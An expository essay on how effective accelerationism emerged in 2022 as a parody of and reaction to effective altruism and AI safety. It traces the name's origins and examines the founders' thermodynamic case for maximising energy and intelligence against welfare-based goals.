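# Effective accelerationism's self-definition against effective altruism

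## Effective altruism, AI safety and accelerationism before 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible, and they oppose central control of it. The name parodies effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some of them work to make advanced AI less dangerous. The name also draws on accelerationism, a family of theories whose proponents want to intensify capitalism and technology instead of restraining them. Effective altruism and accelerationism are both at least a decade older than e/acc.

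### Effective altruism

The EA movement started in 2011, with philosophers at Oxford among its founders, though its members usually trace the idea further back. Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, points to an essay that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, during a famine in Bangladesh. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argues that anyone ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter little compared with a death, and that people ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This principle makes no exception for distance, so a reader who accepts it has to explain why a child dying of a preventable disease abroad is a different case.

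Singer argued that people should give, and effective altruists added the question of where. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, define EA as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it without breaking moral constraints such as those against lying or stealing. They call it a project rather than a moral theory so that people can take part without being utilitarians, who hold that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. "Good" here means well-being, and everyone's counts equally. Effective altruists also aim to be neutral between causes, choosing problems by how much good their money or time would do there, regardless of personal ties.

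When MacAskill and Pummer wrote, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that preventing one death from malaria with bednets cost around $3,500, while the US government typically valued a life at around $9.5 million, some 2,700 times as much. Most problems lack such good figures, so effective altruists ask how large a problem is, how far extra work would help, and how many people are already working on it. For instance, about 1,400 times as many animals pass through American factory farms as through pet shelters, yet the shelters receive about $5 billion a year and campaigns against factory farming about $97 million.

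When outcomes are uncertain, effective altruists usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 100,000 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so by this measure it is better than saving 500 for certain.

This way of thinking led to three cause areas: global poverty and health, animal welfare, and the long-term future. Effective altruists share a method, but it does not settle how to rank these areas, and they have argued about its results from early on. MacAskill and Pummer allow that the best work in one area may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the best work in another. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists how to weigh animals and future generations against people alive now as a question still under study.

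### Longtermism and AI safety

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It follows fairly quickly from EA's premises if people count equally whenever they live, as well as wherever, and if the future could contain very many people. MacAskill and Pummer note that Earth alone could host around 10^16 people (ten million billion) over the next billion years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, so nearly all of those lives depend on avoiding such a catastrophe. Reducing its probability by one in ten trillion would then save 10^16 × 10^-13 = 1,000 lives in expectation, which is worth as much as saving 1,000 people today for certain, and any larger reduction would be worth more.

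MacAskill and Pummer present this reasoning as an objection to EA, since it seems to require effective altruists to prefer remote chances over near-certain rescues. They answer that EA does not assume any of the steps. A person may doubt that creating happy people is comparably good to saving existing people, or may refuse to let tiny probabilities dominate a decision. Reasonable people inside and outside the movement disagree on both points.

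For many who accepted the argument, AI became the leading worry. The big AI laboratories aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. If they succeed, research might speed up sharply, and people would share the world with systems more capable than themselves. Effective altruists often compare this to the position of chimpanzees, whose future now depends mostly on what humans decide. They also gave the problem priority because they considered it neglected. By the movement's own estimate, around 2022 a couple of hundred researchers worked on keeping such systems in line with human values, while tens of thousands worked on making AI more powerful. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction.

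Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about advanced AI since the early 2000s, before effective altruism existed. A community known as the rationalists later formed around his essays and the forum LessWrong. Its members wanted to reason more accurately about everything, including AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the case for concern to a wide public in 2014. EA contributed money, career advice and recruits to the field. People inspired by EA worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to found a research centre at Berkeley, and others helped start safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

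Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of effective altruists had changed their preferred cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Support for longtermist causes was higher among more involved groups, a pattern Moss and Schmiess also found in another round of the survey. An outsider who met EA through its organisers and full-time staff would therefore have seen more support for longtermism than there was across the whole membership.

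Effective altruists never all shared the same priorities. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that AI risk and global poverty tied for the top, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. They split into two camps over the statement that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. That statement is stronger than longtermism as defined above, so the split probably understates sympathy for longtermism.

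One can also fear AI without being a longtermist. A commenter on the 2024 results argued that if dangerous AI may arrive within ten years, the people already alive are reason enough to worry. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share to longtermist causes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the option's label included "global catastrophic risks", which someone worried only about the present generation could also support. But agreement with the statement about the long-term future also correlated strongly with concern about AI. The same people tend to hold both views, though neither view requires the other.

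EA, longtermism, rationalism and AI safety overlap in people, money and institutions. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), an estimate from the EA careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd counted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, among the movement's most central organisations. But people can be involved in one of the four without the others. A donor who buys bednets on GiveWell's advice may be a committed effective altruist with no opinion about AI, and an engineer may work on AI safety with no interest in charity or in people living a million years from now. E/acc's founders encountered the four mostly where they overlap, in and around the technology industry.

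### Accelerationism and its factions

Accelerationism, by contrast, grew out of French philosophy. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the movement of the market instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s Nick Land, then a lecturer at the University of Warwick, took up this idea with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed it with cyberpunk fiction, dance music and the theory of feedback systems.

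Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) starts with the thermostat, an example of negative feedback. When a room drifts from the set temperature, the thermostat pushes it back. In positive feedback, each change enlarges the next. Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other on, and the tighter the circuit becomes, the more it runs by itself. In his view, capitalism has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

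Land goes further and treats this process as a kind of intelligence. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek had already described markets as devices for processing information that no single person holds. Land takes this idea literally and sees capitalism as something like an artificial intelligence that is already at work and will eventually produce machines that surpass humans and dispense with them. In the 1990s he used the word "technocapital" for technology and markets regarded as one self-reinforcing process, and e/acc's founders later adopted the term.

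Land's theory leaves people little to decide. Land thinks the time available for collective decisions is shrinking as events speed up, so that by the time the public debates acceleration, it is too late to do much about it. Land also does not offer any benefit to humanity as a reason to welcome the process, and calls it "inherently nihilistic". Effective altruists begin by asking whose lives go better or worse, but Land's theory has no place for that question. A reader could accept Land's description and conclude that somebody ought to try to slow the process down. Land drew the opposite conclusion. After moving to Shanghai, Land came to regard democracy and equality as what was slowing the process, and favoured states run like companies under a chief executive.

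Benjamin Noys, a critic of the tendency, coined "accelerationism" in its present sense around 2010, and Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted it in a 2013 manifesto for the left. They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, and that the left should take over capitalism's infrastructure, including its planning and automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism. Land dismissed the project, arguing that it depended on an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration. In his view, anything that reliably feeds acceleration is capital.

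Online, the first two accelerationist camps called themselves l/acc and r/acc, for left and right, and later camps copied the form, according to the magazine 421. A third, u/acc, for "unconditional", appeared around 2016. Its adherents thought both sides had attached political conditions to a process that nobody can direct. *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) accepts the complaint that u/acc "lacks praxis", at least in the left's usual sense of organised political action guided by theory. *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* denies that this amounts to doing nothing, and quotes the u/acc writer Vincent Garton, whose advice was "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go." Other variants followed, and *U/Acc Primer* lists g/acc, bl/acc and z/acc among them.

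Outsiders often reduce accelerationism to a wish to hurry capitalism to its collapse. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, quoted at length in the primer, answers that nobody in the movement's main anthology held that position, including Land, who likes capitalism and wants more of it. The correction had little effect. According to *Nowhere Fast*, a 2023 history of the term, by the late 2010s most people knew accelerationism from the manifestos of white supremacists, who used the word to mean provoking social conflict through violence. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) also describes the original movement as faded, especially on the left, and counts e/acc among the few places where the word has resurfaced. By 2022, the word had several incompatible meanings, and anyone on Twitter could coin a new variant by putting a letter before "/acc".

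### Effective altruism's standing in 2022

EA, meanwhile, was at its richest. In July 2021 Todd, of 80,000 Hours, estimated that about $46 billion was committed to EA causes. Roughly $22.5 billion of that was the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, intended to give most of his share away. Together these two sources made up about 85% of the total. Todd warned that the estimate could easily be off by $10 billion and that FTX's value could fall by 80% in a crash. A talk later that year, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, widened the margin of error to a factor of five in either direction. A year later, Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* still found the estimate roughly right.

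These were mostly promises and paper wealth. Actual giving ran at around $420 million a year, about 1% of the total, and the movement had perhaps 7,400 active members. EA was tiny compared with the $499 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2022. It had influence because it concentrated its money in fields with few other funders, such as AI safety, where a modest sum could change who got hired and what they studied. Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI, and people interested in EA held senior government posts in London and Washington. *Caring about the future doesn’t mean ignoring the present* (2022) reports that effective altruist funding for global health, an older cause, had just had its best year ever, even as the movement's institutions turned towards long-term risks.

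The name e/acc appeared on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. FTX collapsed six months later, and the fortune Bankman-Fried had promised to EA causes was lost. The founders of e/acc had therefore chosen EA as their target while it was still wealthy and confident, before the scandal gave EA's critics their easiest argument.

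## How the name was chosen in 2022 and what each half means

The earliest known uses of the name are in a handful of tweets and one newsletter that a group of pseudonymous Twitter users wrote within about a day of each other at the end of May 2022.

### The first posts

Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, includes screenshots of the posts. On 31 May a user called jayden (@creatine_cycle) announced having "invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @BasedBeff and @bayeslord. At 12:12 a.m., swarthy (@zestular) replied with the abbreviation "e/acc" and the words it stood for. Neither post mentioned effective altruism.

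Swarthy published a newsletter about the idea the same day. This account of it relies on Know Your Meme, which shows the newsletter's numbered points as images and summarises the rest. According to that summary, swarthy defended e/acc against two "misconceptions": that it was the same as EA, and that it was right-accelerationism, the pro-capitalist camp. The name was less than a day old, so few people can have confused it with EA yet, and swarthy probably expected readers to take "effective" as a sign that the two were related.

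In the numbered points, swarthy argued that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve consciousness, and illustrated this with a 2018 tweet by Elon Musk about spreading life to other planets. In this account, technocapital is growing more powerful and nobody can stop it. Technology makes it easier to wipe out conscious life, but stalling progress also has risks. Whoever first controls advanced AI will have enormous influence over what follows, and people can still affect how the change comes about. In the last point, swarthy defined e/acc as a set of ideas and practices meant to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", the hypothetical point at which technology and markets change too fast for humans to predict, and so to let consciousness flourish.

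Beff Jezos, the owner of @BasedBeff, added on 1 June that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers have "had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. He said others should help "unleash the beast" or get out of the way. He did not name EA either. His description fitted effective altruists, who were paying for AI safety research and advising governments, but it also fitted regulators and company executives. Only the name "effective accelerationism" pointed to EA in particular.

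### The founders' account

The founders confirmed the connection about nine months later in a Twitter Space (a live audio chat) with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Beff recalls a few regulars who met in such chats to discuss the meaning of life and where civilisation was heading. They bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and more broadly on the "hall monitors" who in Beff's view wanted to run other people's lives. Beff said they "decided to troll them a bit" because EA was popular at the time.

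Bayeslord remembered five or ten people in these chats, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. Over a month or two, they worked out a set of beliefs that they thought many people already held but had no word for, and gave it a "joke label". The early posts look like the work of a very small circle. One of Beff's tweets that swarthy quoted in the newsletter had one retweet and three likes.

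Both founders also gave more serious motives. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" had worried bayeslord, who read it as recommending world government and global surveillance to protect against dangerous technology. Bayeslord said this began to seem plausible once people like Sam Bankman-Fried were gaining money and political influence. Beff wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity" among gifted friends who had become depressed about the future after reading LessWrong.

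These motives are compatible, since people can tease a movement they also fear. The two founders disagree more about how much they planned. Bayeslord described an experiment whose success surprised them, while Beff said in the same conversation that they had designed e/acc as a weapon of "memetic warfare". Beff was speaking after the movement had caught on, and could easily have remembered a joke as a strategy. He also admitted to The New Atlantis that his first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious post. That admission and bayeslord's "joke label" fit the tweets of May 2022 better than Beff's claim of design does.

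Accounts of who invented e/acc differ too. Jayden's tweet credited the whole group. Beff told Andreessen he thought "Zesty" had come up with the name, which matches swarthy's handle and the reply of 31 May. By then swarthy had stopped posting, and another speaker described him as "lost to the wind". In July 2022, Beff and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which became the movement's manifesto, had still referred readers to "the original post by Swarthy". Later writers mostly left swarthy out. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (December 2023), by Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, calls e/acc Beff's "brainchild". Most likely, swarthy coined the name, or at least posted it first, and Beff and bayeslord did most to give it a doctrine and an audience.

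That same month Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Soon afterwards, Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that journalists had matched his voice in recorded talks to Beff's voice in audio chats and had gone through company filings. He confirmed it because, as he put it, they had him cornered. Bayeslord remained anonymous.

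Verdon, who posted as Beff, had spent years applying machine learning to quantum computing, so he was one of the fed-up engineers he wrote about in the post of 1 June. He said he wrote the manifesto around the time he founded Extropic, which develops computing hardware for AI. He therefore had a commercial interest in fast AI development as well as a philosophical one. There is no sign that he chose the label to promote the company, and he kept the two identities apart until Forbes connected them.

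### Parody, rival brand or inversion

The founders say the name "effective accelerationism" began as a parody of effective altruism (EA), and outsiders also took it that way. The New Atlantis calls it a "jab" and Torres calls it a "riff". The wording alone doesn't show mockery, since a play on a name can also be admiring. Verdon's pseudonym, "Beff Jezos", plays on the name of Jeff Bezos, whom he ranks among the best entrepreneurs of all time. The founders' testimony about trolling shows that "effective accelerationism" was a joke at EA's expense.

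The founders of e/acc arrived at the name through parody, but they were putting forward their own view as well as making fun of EA. Other names of the same kind were only jokes. In Language Log's *Effective X* (2023), a post on a blog run by linguists, the writer wonders whether "Effective Prescriptivism" and "Effective Functionalism" will be next. A commenter passes on a proposal for "Effective Effectivism", whose founder would create ideologies with "effective" in the title that actually are effective at something. These jokes work without anyone believing anything, and nobody wrote a programme for them, whereas Swarthy had written one for e/acc by the end of the first day.

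The name could also be a rival brand, a label for something presented as better than EA and aimed at the same public. Beff certainly wanted the same public. The friends he hoped to cheer up were LessWrong readers, and he told Fridman that EA had at first given engineers and intellectuals a healthy sense of community. He wanted to build a community too, of people who would support each other in doing hard things. Molly White makes the point more harshly in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, writing that both labels give anyone who adopts them an easy way to "brand themselves" as deep-thinking do-gooders. The rival-brand reading fits 2023, when well-known investors and company founders were adding "e/acc" to their display names. It fits May 2022 less well, when a dozen people were talking in the middle of the night and had little reason to think about competing for followers.

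The name "effective accelerationism" only partly inverts "effective altruism", if inversion means keeping a question, form or phrase of the original while reversing its answer or value. The founders kept "effective" and replaced "altruism", but the opposite of altruism is selfishness, not acceleration. Since the opposite of acceleration is slowing down, the name is a reversal only to someone who thinks effective altruists are fundamentally people who want to slow technology.

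In 2022 that description fit most effective altruists poorly, whether they bought bednets or worked on safety inside AI companies. Beff and bayeslord were more exact in the July notes, where they contrasted e/acc with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". Mother Jones calls e/acc a "repudiation" of effective altruism, which is broader than the disagreement the founders had described.

Although the name leaves out "altruism", Torres reports that Verdon calls e/acc a form of it, "emergent altruism", which is meant to arise from the bottom up through market competition. On this account, he accepts the aim of benefiting others but objects to effective altruists' confidence that they can plan how to do it.

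### "Effective"

When asked what "effective" meant in the name, Verdon said it meant finding the actions with "the highest impact on the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization" (quoted in Torres). Torres compares this with a line from EA's official website that describes the aim as finding where one more person can have the greatest impact. In both, a person estimates how much each available action would contribute to a single goal and chooses the one that contributes most, giving no weight to custom, personal ties or good intentions in themselves.

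MacAskill and Pummer's goal is well-being, whereas Verdon's is the growth of civilisation, which could in principle continue even as many people's lives got worse.

Verdon gave this explanation well after the name was chosen, and he did not coin it, so it cannot show what swarthy had in mind. "Effective" may have started out as simply the funny half. Still, swarthy's definition of 31 May already has the same form, since it is an instruction to maximise a probability. Longtermists had been asking how to make a catastrophe less likely, while swarthy asked how to make the singularity more likely. The definition is a much clearer inversion than the name, because it keeps the form of the longtermists' question but makes a goal of the sort of runaway change that AI safety researchers wanted to delay until they knew how to make it safe.

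The founders adopted less of EA's method for comparing options. Neither swarthy's ten points nor Verdon's definition includes a way to tell whether, say, a battery company expands civilisation more than a rocket company does. Verdon advised Fridman's listeners to build companies rather than nonprofits, because a profitable company sustains itself, while a nonprofit has to stop its work when its money runs out. This advice suggests that he would leave the comparison to the market. An effective altruist could answer that some of the best opportunities exist because nobody can profit from them, such as providing nets to children at risk of malaria whose parents cannot pay.

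### "/acc"

The other half of the name comes from Nick Land's followers, who had been putting letters in front of "/acc" for years. In the older labels, the letter stood for a political stance. "Effective" doesn't fit that pattern because it is a standard for judging actions. One advantage is that "e/acc" starts with the initials of effective altruism, separated by a slash.

Some of the founders' objections to EA were already present in this scene. *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* explains that a critique of institutions was always part of what "unconditional" meant in u/acc. Someone who came to e/acc from u/acc would have had reasons to distrust gatekeepers even without any contact with effective altruists.

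But the u/acc writers also doubted that anyone could direct the process, and it makes little sense to look for effective actions if actions make no difference. Swarthy wrote in the newsletter's third point that nobody can stop technocapital, and in its ninth, in capital letters, that humans have agency right now. Taken strictly, the third point undermines the definition of e/acc, because no one can raise the probability of a singularity that is already certain. Swarthy's remark about extinction suggests a way to reconcile the two points. If technology might destroy conscious life before the singularity arrives, then people can affect which comes first, even though they can't stop the acceleration. This reading brings e/acc closer to the longtermists, who also think that a great future depends on getting through a dangerous period.

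The newsletter's opening line describes accelerationism as "the self-awareness of capitalism", a phrase that appears to come from the introduction Land wrote in 2017. In a footnote to the July notes, Beff and bayeslord also credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Yet swarthy reportedly rejected the right-accelerationist label, and Verdon maintained that the movement was neither left nor right. Unlike Land, the founders also gave the process a purpose, with swarthy welcoming it for the sake of consciousness. They thus kept Land's description of technocapital but reversed his judgment about whether it serves any good. By the definition above, they inverted Land's position at least as clearly as they inverted EA's.

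People from the older accelerationist scene did not recognise e/acc as theirs. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as "rubbish" and a "rebranding" of free-market optimism for the age of AI. The founders' talk with Andreessen partly supports this complaint. Andreessen said that most accelerationists on the left and right want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and economic growth, because slow growth harms human welfare and turns politics into a fight over fixed resources. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Beff replied, "Nailed it." Someone could accept all of Andreessen's definition without having heard of Land or effective altruism.

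EA therefore explains the word "effective" and why people in the technology industry found the name funny in the spring of 2022, but it explains much less of what the name stood for. On 30 May, the day before swarthy's reply, Bayeslord had written that "the train isn't slowing down" and that nobody could redesign the economy to avoid what was coming. The group already had Land's vocabulary and a dislike of gatekeepers, and could have used a different letter before the slash in "e/acc". If Beff's recollection is right, though, the group might never have formed without effective altruists to laugh at.

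## What should be maximised: energy and intelligence, or welfare

Beff and bayeslord gave e/acc a goal of its own in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they published on 10 July 2022, about six weeks after the name appeared. Effective altruists wanted more well-being. The founders of e/acc replaced that goal with a civilisation that keeps growing in energy and intelligence, though none of them wanted people to be worse off. They took this goal from physics, which they thought also gave people a reason to pursue it.

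### The argument from thermodynamics

The argument begins with a physical explanation of how lifelike order arises, proposed by Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England suggests that when an outside source such as sunlight keeps pumping energy into a collection of matter, the matter tends to end up in arrangements that formed by absorbing a lot of this energy and giving it off as heat. He calls this dissipative adaptation.

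According to Beff and bayeslord, life emerged in this way. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). In their view, living things reproduce because two organisms use up free energy faster than one, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.

Beff and bayeslord treat intelligence as a faster form of this adaptation. A species may need thousands of generations to adapt to a new source of food, but a clever animal can learn to find it in an afternoon. Individuals also form larger units, such as companies and states, which the founders call "meta-organisms". In a capitalist economy these compete for resources, which tend to go to those most useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism thus does for civilisation roughly what a brain does for an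 animal, so the founders conclude that it is a form of intelligence. They base much of their case for competition over central control on this conclusion.

Beff and bayeslord say e/acc's task is to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean helping along a statistical bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract more and more free energy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon, the man behind the Beff account, later described life as a sort of fire that seeks out free energy to grow. He pointed out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

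### What England's work establishes

Scientific American quoted England's view that the origin of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", a bolder claim than he makes in his papers.

They build on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some molecules as they jostle about in warm water, and then playing the film backwards. Newton's laws allow both versions, but one may be much likelier than the other:

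P(forwards) / P(backwards) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat the molecules release into the water in the forward version, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. If the molecules release 10 kT of heat, the forward version is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reverse.

Releasing heat therefore makes a change hard to undo, but a change that releases a lot of heat isn't necessarily more likely than one that releases little. A log would release a lot of heat by burning, yet it can lie in a shed for decades if nobody lights it. Marsh (2022) makes the general point in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, crediting an anonymous referee, and calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". Beff and bayeslord skip over the difference between being hard to undo and being likely when they argue from the Crooks relation that the universe favours whatever captures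 and dissipates the most energy.

England and two colleagues did compare different outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived an equation for how much likelier a system is to end up in one state than in another. Four things matter:

- how many microscopic arrangements each state includes, since disordered states have more of them;
- how easily the system can get there and back, which depends on the barriers in between;
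- how much heat the system releases on average along the way;
- how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

More heat makes an outcome more likely if the other three factors are equal. But variation makes an outcome less likely and can cancel the advantage entirely, so the paper states explicitly that maximising average heat alone is not a likely result.

They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three dips, with equal barriers on either side. When they make the left-hand dip and its barrier rise and fall, the particle becomes more likely to hop left, and it releases heat when it does. At the best moment, with barriers of 10 kT, it is about 150 times as likely to hop left as right. They had to design the example carefully so that a return from either side was equally likely. They note that elsewhere, much of the heat in such systems comes from cycling through the same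 states.

Their prediction also concerns how much energy a structure absorbed while it was forming, which may differ from how much it can absorb afterwards. Marsh describes a simulation of simple chemistry by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbed energy drove lasting change, but the final states were worse at absorbing energy than the earlier ones. This poses a difficulty for Beff and bayeslord, whose argument requires matter to keep getting better at absorbing energy.

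England's earlier work on reproduction supports them more. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England calculates the least heat that a bacterium must release when it divides. The reverse process, in which one of two bacteria falls apart into the food it came from, is extremely unlikely, so by the same logic as above, division must release a lot of heat. For *E. coli*, the minimum is at most about 85 kT for each bond between amino acids in its proteins, and the actual figure is 220 kT. Reproduction therefore always releases heat, and the minimum rises when organisms grow faster or build more durable copies.

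But the bacterium also looks efficient by the same numbers. It releases less than three times the minimum heat, and England remarks that if it released half as much, it would be close to the limit of what is possible. If evolution favoured heat for its own sake, one might expect the bacterium to waste much more. A defender of e/acc could answer that efficient bacteria multiply until they have used up all the food, so the colony as a whole releases a lot of heat.

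Even with that answer, there would be no general rule that more dissipation is better for living things. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, looked for one and found counterexamples. In their model of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, they varied the concentration of its fuel from 1 to 10 millimolar. Kinesin worked most efficiently at about 3.5 millimolar. Above that, it dissipated more energy and worked less efficiently. In their model of a daily biological clock, the rhythm was also steadiest at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

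Torres, in Truthdig, calls England's theory highly speculative and complains that Verdon presents it as established science. This criticism is fair for dissipative adaptation but too harsh for England's calculation about reproduction. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived the relation behind that calculation from different assumptions. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), he concludes that it rests on serious physical ideas, but that the biological discussion deserves further scrutiny.

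None of these papers deals with companies or economies. Beff and bayeslord follow England fairly closely up to and including evolution, since Perunov and colleagues also say that the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts coincide for things that copy themselves. From intelligence onwards, they point to a resemblance but offer no calculation. A bank can outcompete a steelworks for investment while using a tiny fraction of the energy, and nobody has derived that result from the heat they give off. Capitalism may still be a good way of finding and using resources, but economists would need evidence about economies to show it.

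### Measuring progress in watts

To say how far a civilisation has come, Verdon uses the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to classify the extraterrestrial civilisations that astronomers might detect. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II uses the star's whole output, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale with the formula

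K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the EA movement, puts humanity's power at about 12 trillion watts, or 1.2 × 10^13. The logarithm of that number is about 13.08, so K is 7.08 / 10, or about 0.71. Using ten times as much energy would add only 0.1 and bring humanity to 0.81. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, which is roughly tenfold per century, people would need nearly three centuries to reach 1.

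Ord's figure comes from an appendix to his book *The Precipice*, which Torres quotes, where he adds a Type IV for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. Verdon told Fridman he wasn't sure he believed in a Type IV, so on this point Ord, an effective altruist, has the grander vision. Both movements have members who hope for an enormous civilisation among the stars, but they differ over what would make it good.

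Effective altruists usually care about welfare, and value energy for what it contributes to welfare. Torres quotes William MacAskill, another of EA's founders, as writing that a civilisation twice as large would be twice as good, but only if its people are sufficiently well-off. A crowded galaxy in which everyone was miserable would score highly on the Kardashev scale, but MacAskill would presumably count it as a disaster.

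Verdon considers welfare the wrong target. He told Fridman that both movements are trying to do good but disagree about the "loss function", the machine-learning term for the quantity a system learns to minimise. He said that effective altruists count "hedons", or units of pleasure, which can lead them to spend their efforts on the pain of farmed shrimp, or to approve of wireheading, in which people stimulate their brains to feel good all the time and accomplish nothing. He argued that energy is physical and objective, and leaves few ways to cheat.

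The idea that welfare is only pleasure is one theory among several. A person who thinks that a good life also includes friendship, knowledge or getting what one wants can reject wireheading and remain an effective altruist. Verdon has a better point about measurement. Nobody can measure a shrimp's suffering directly, so effective altruists have to make contestable guesses about how it compares with a human's.

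Energy use is easy to game as a measure of success. A government could raise its country's score by running electric heaters in an empty desert. Replacing old light bulbs with LEDs would lower the score, if nothing else changed, even though everyone would have just as much light. Verdon might reply that in a market nobody would pay to heat the desert. That is probably true, but then energy matters as a rough sign that people are getting what they want, which is much closer to a welfare argument than a thermodynamic one.

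The founders sometimes treat energy as a means. In another post, which Fridman read out, they listed human flourishing alongside harnessing more energy, and Verdon spoke of a responsibility to the future humans whom a bigger civilisation could support. The notes also refer repeatedly to converting energy into "utility", though Beff and bayeslord never define the term. If utility means well-being, their goal becomes a version of the effective altruists', but if it means whatever helps civilisation grow, their reason for valuing growth is circular.

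### A galaxy without experience

An imaginary case can separate the goal of maximising energy and intelligence from that of maximising welfare. Suppose machines have spread across the Milky Way and use the power of all its stars. They are better than people at engineering and strategy, and they keep building more of themselves. None of them is conscious, so they feel no pleasure, pain or anything else.

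This outcome is a triumph by the Kardashev scale, scoring about 3 and using some 10^23 times as much power as humanity does today. It is worthless by effective altruists' usual standard, because nobody is there to benefit, and would be far worse than worthless if the machines had displaced humanity. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom as counting the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines among the possible existential catastrophes. A minority of philosophers believe that a being with goals could fare well or badly without feeling anything, and they might find some value in the machines' success.

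E/acc's founders would also be unhappy with this galaxy. Swarthy's original newsletter started from the importance of preserving consciousness, and Torres quotes Verdon and a colleague as calling its loss from the universe the "absolute worst outcome". So they can't regard energy and intelligence as the only things that matter, but they deny that such a galaxy would arise. In the notes, Beff and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones.

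The reply depends on another claim in the same list, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. Beff and bayeslord give no argument for this claim, and if it is true, highly intelligent zombies are impossible, so conscious minds would have none to outcompete. Zombies could exist and lose only if an intelligent system could lack consciousness and would perform worse without it.

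Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness either helps with something or comes along with abilities that do. But this is evidence about brains made of cells, which evolution had to build step by step from earlier brains. Engineers may find another way to build intelligence, just as they found a way to fly without flapping wings. If machines could plan and learn just as well without experience, and experience took any extra energy, competition would favour machines without it. Philosophers often define a zombie as a being that behaves exactly as a conscious one would, and such a being could not be at a disadvantage.

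Thermodynamics can't settle the matter. The equation that Perunov and colleagues derived has terms for disorder, barriers, heat and variation in heat, but none for conscious experience. Zombies could also win despite a slight disadvantage if they took over the galaxy before any conscious rival was there to compete.

Even if Beff and bayeslord are right that the machines that win out will be conscious, effective altruists would still worry about whether those machines' lives were good. Conscious machines could suffer, and competition could favour suffering if it is useful, as evolution favoured pain in a great many animals.

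### What nature favours and what is good

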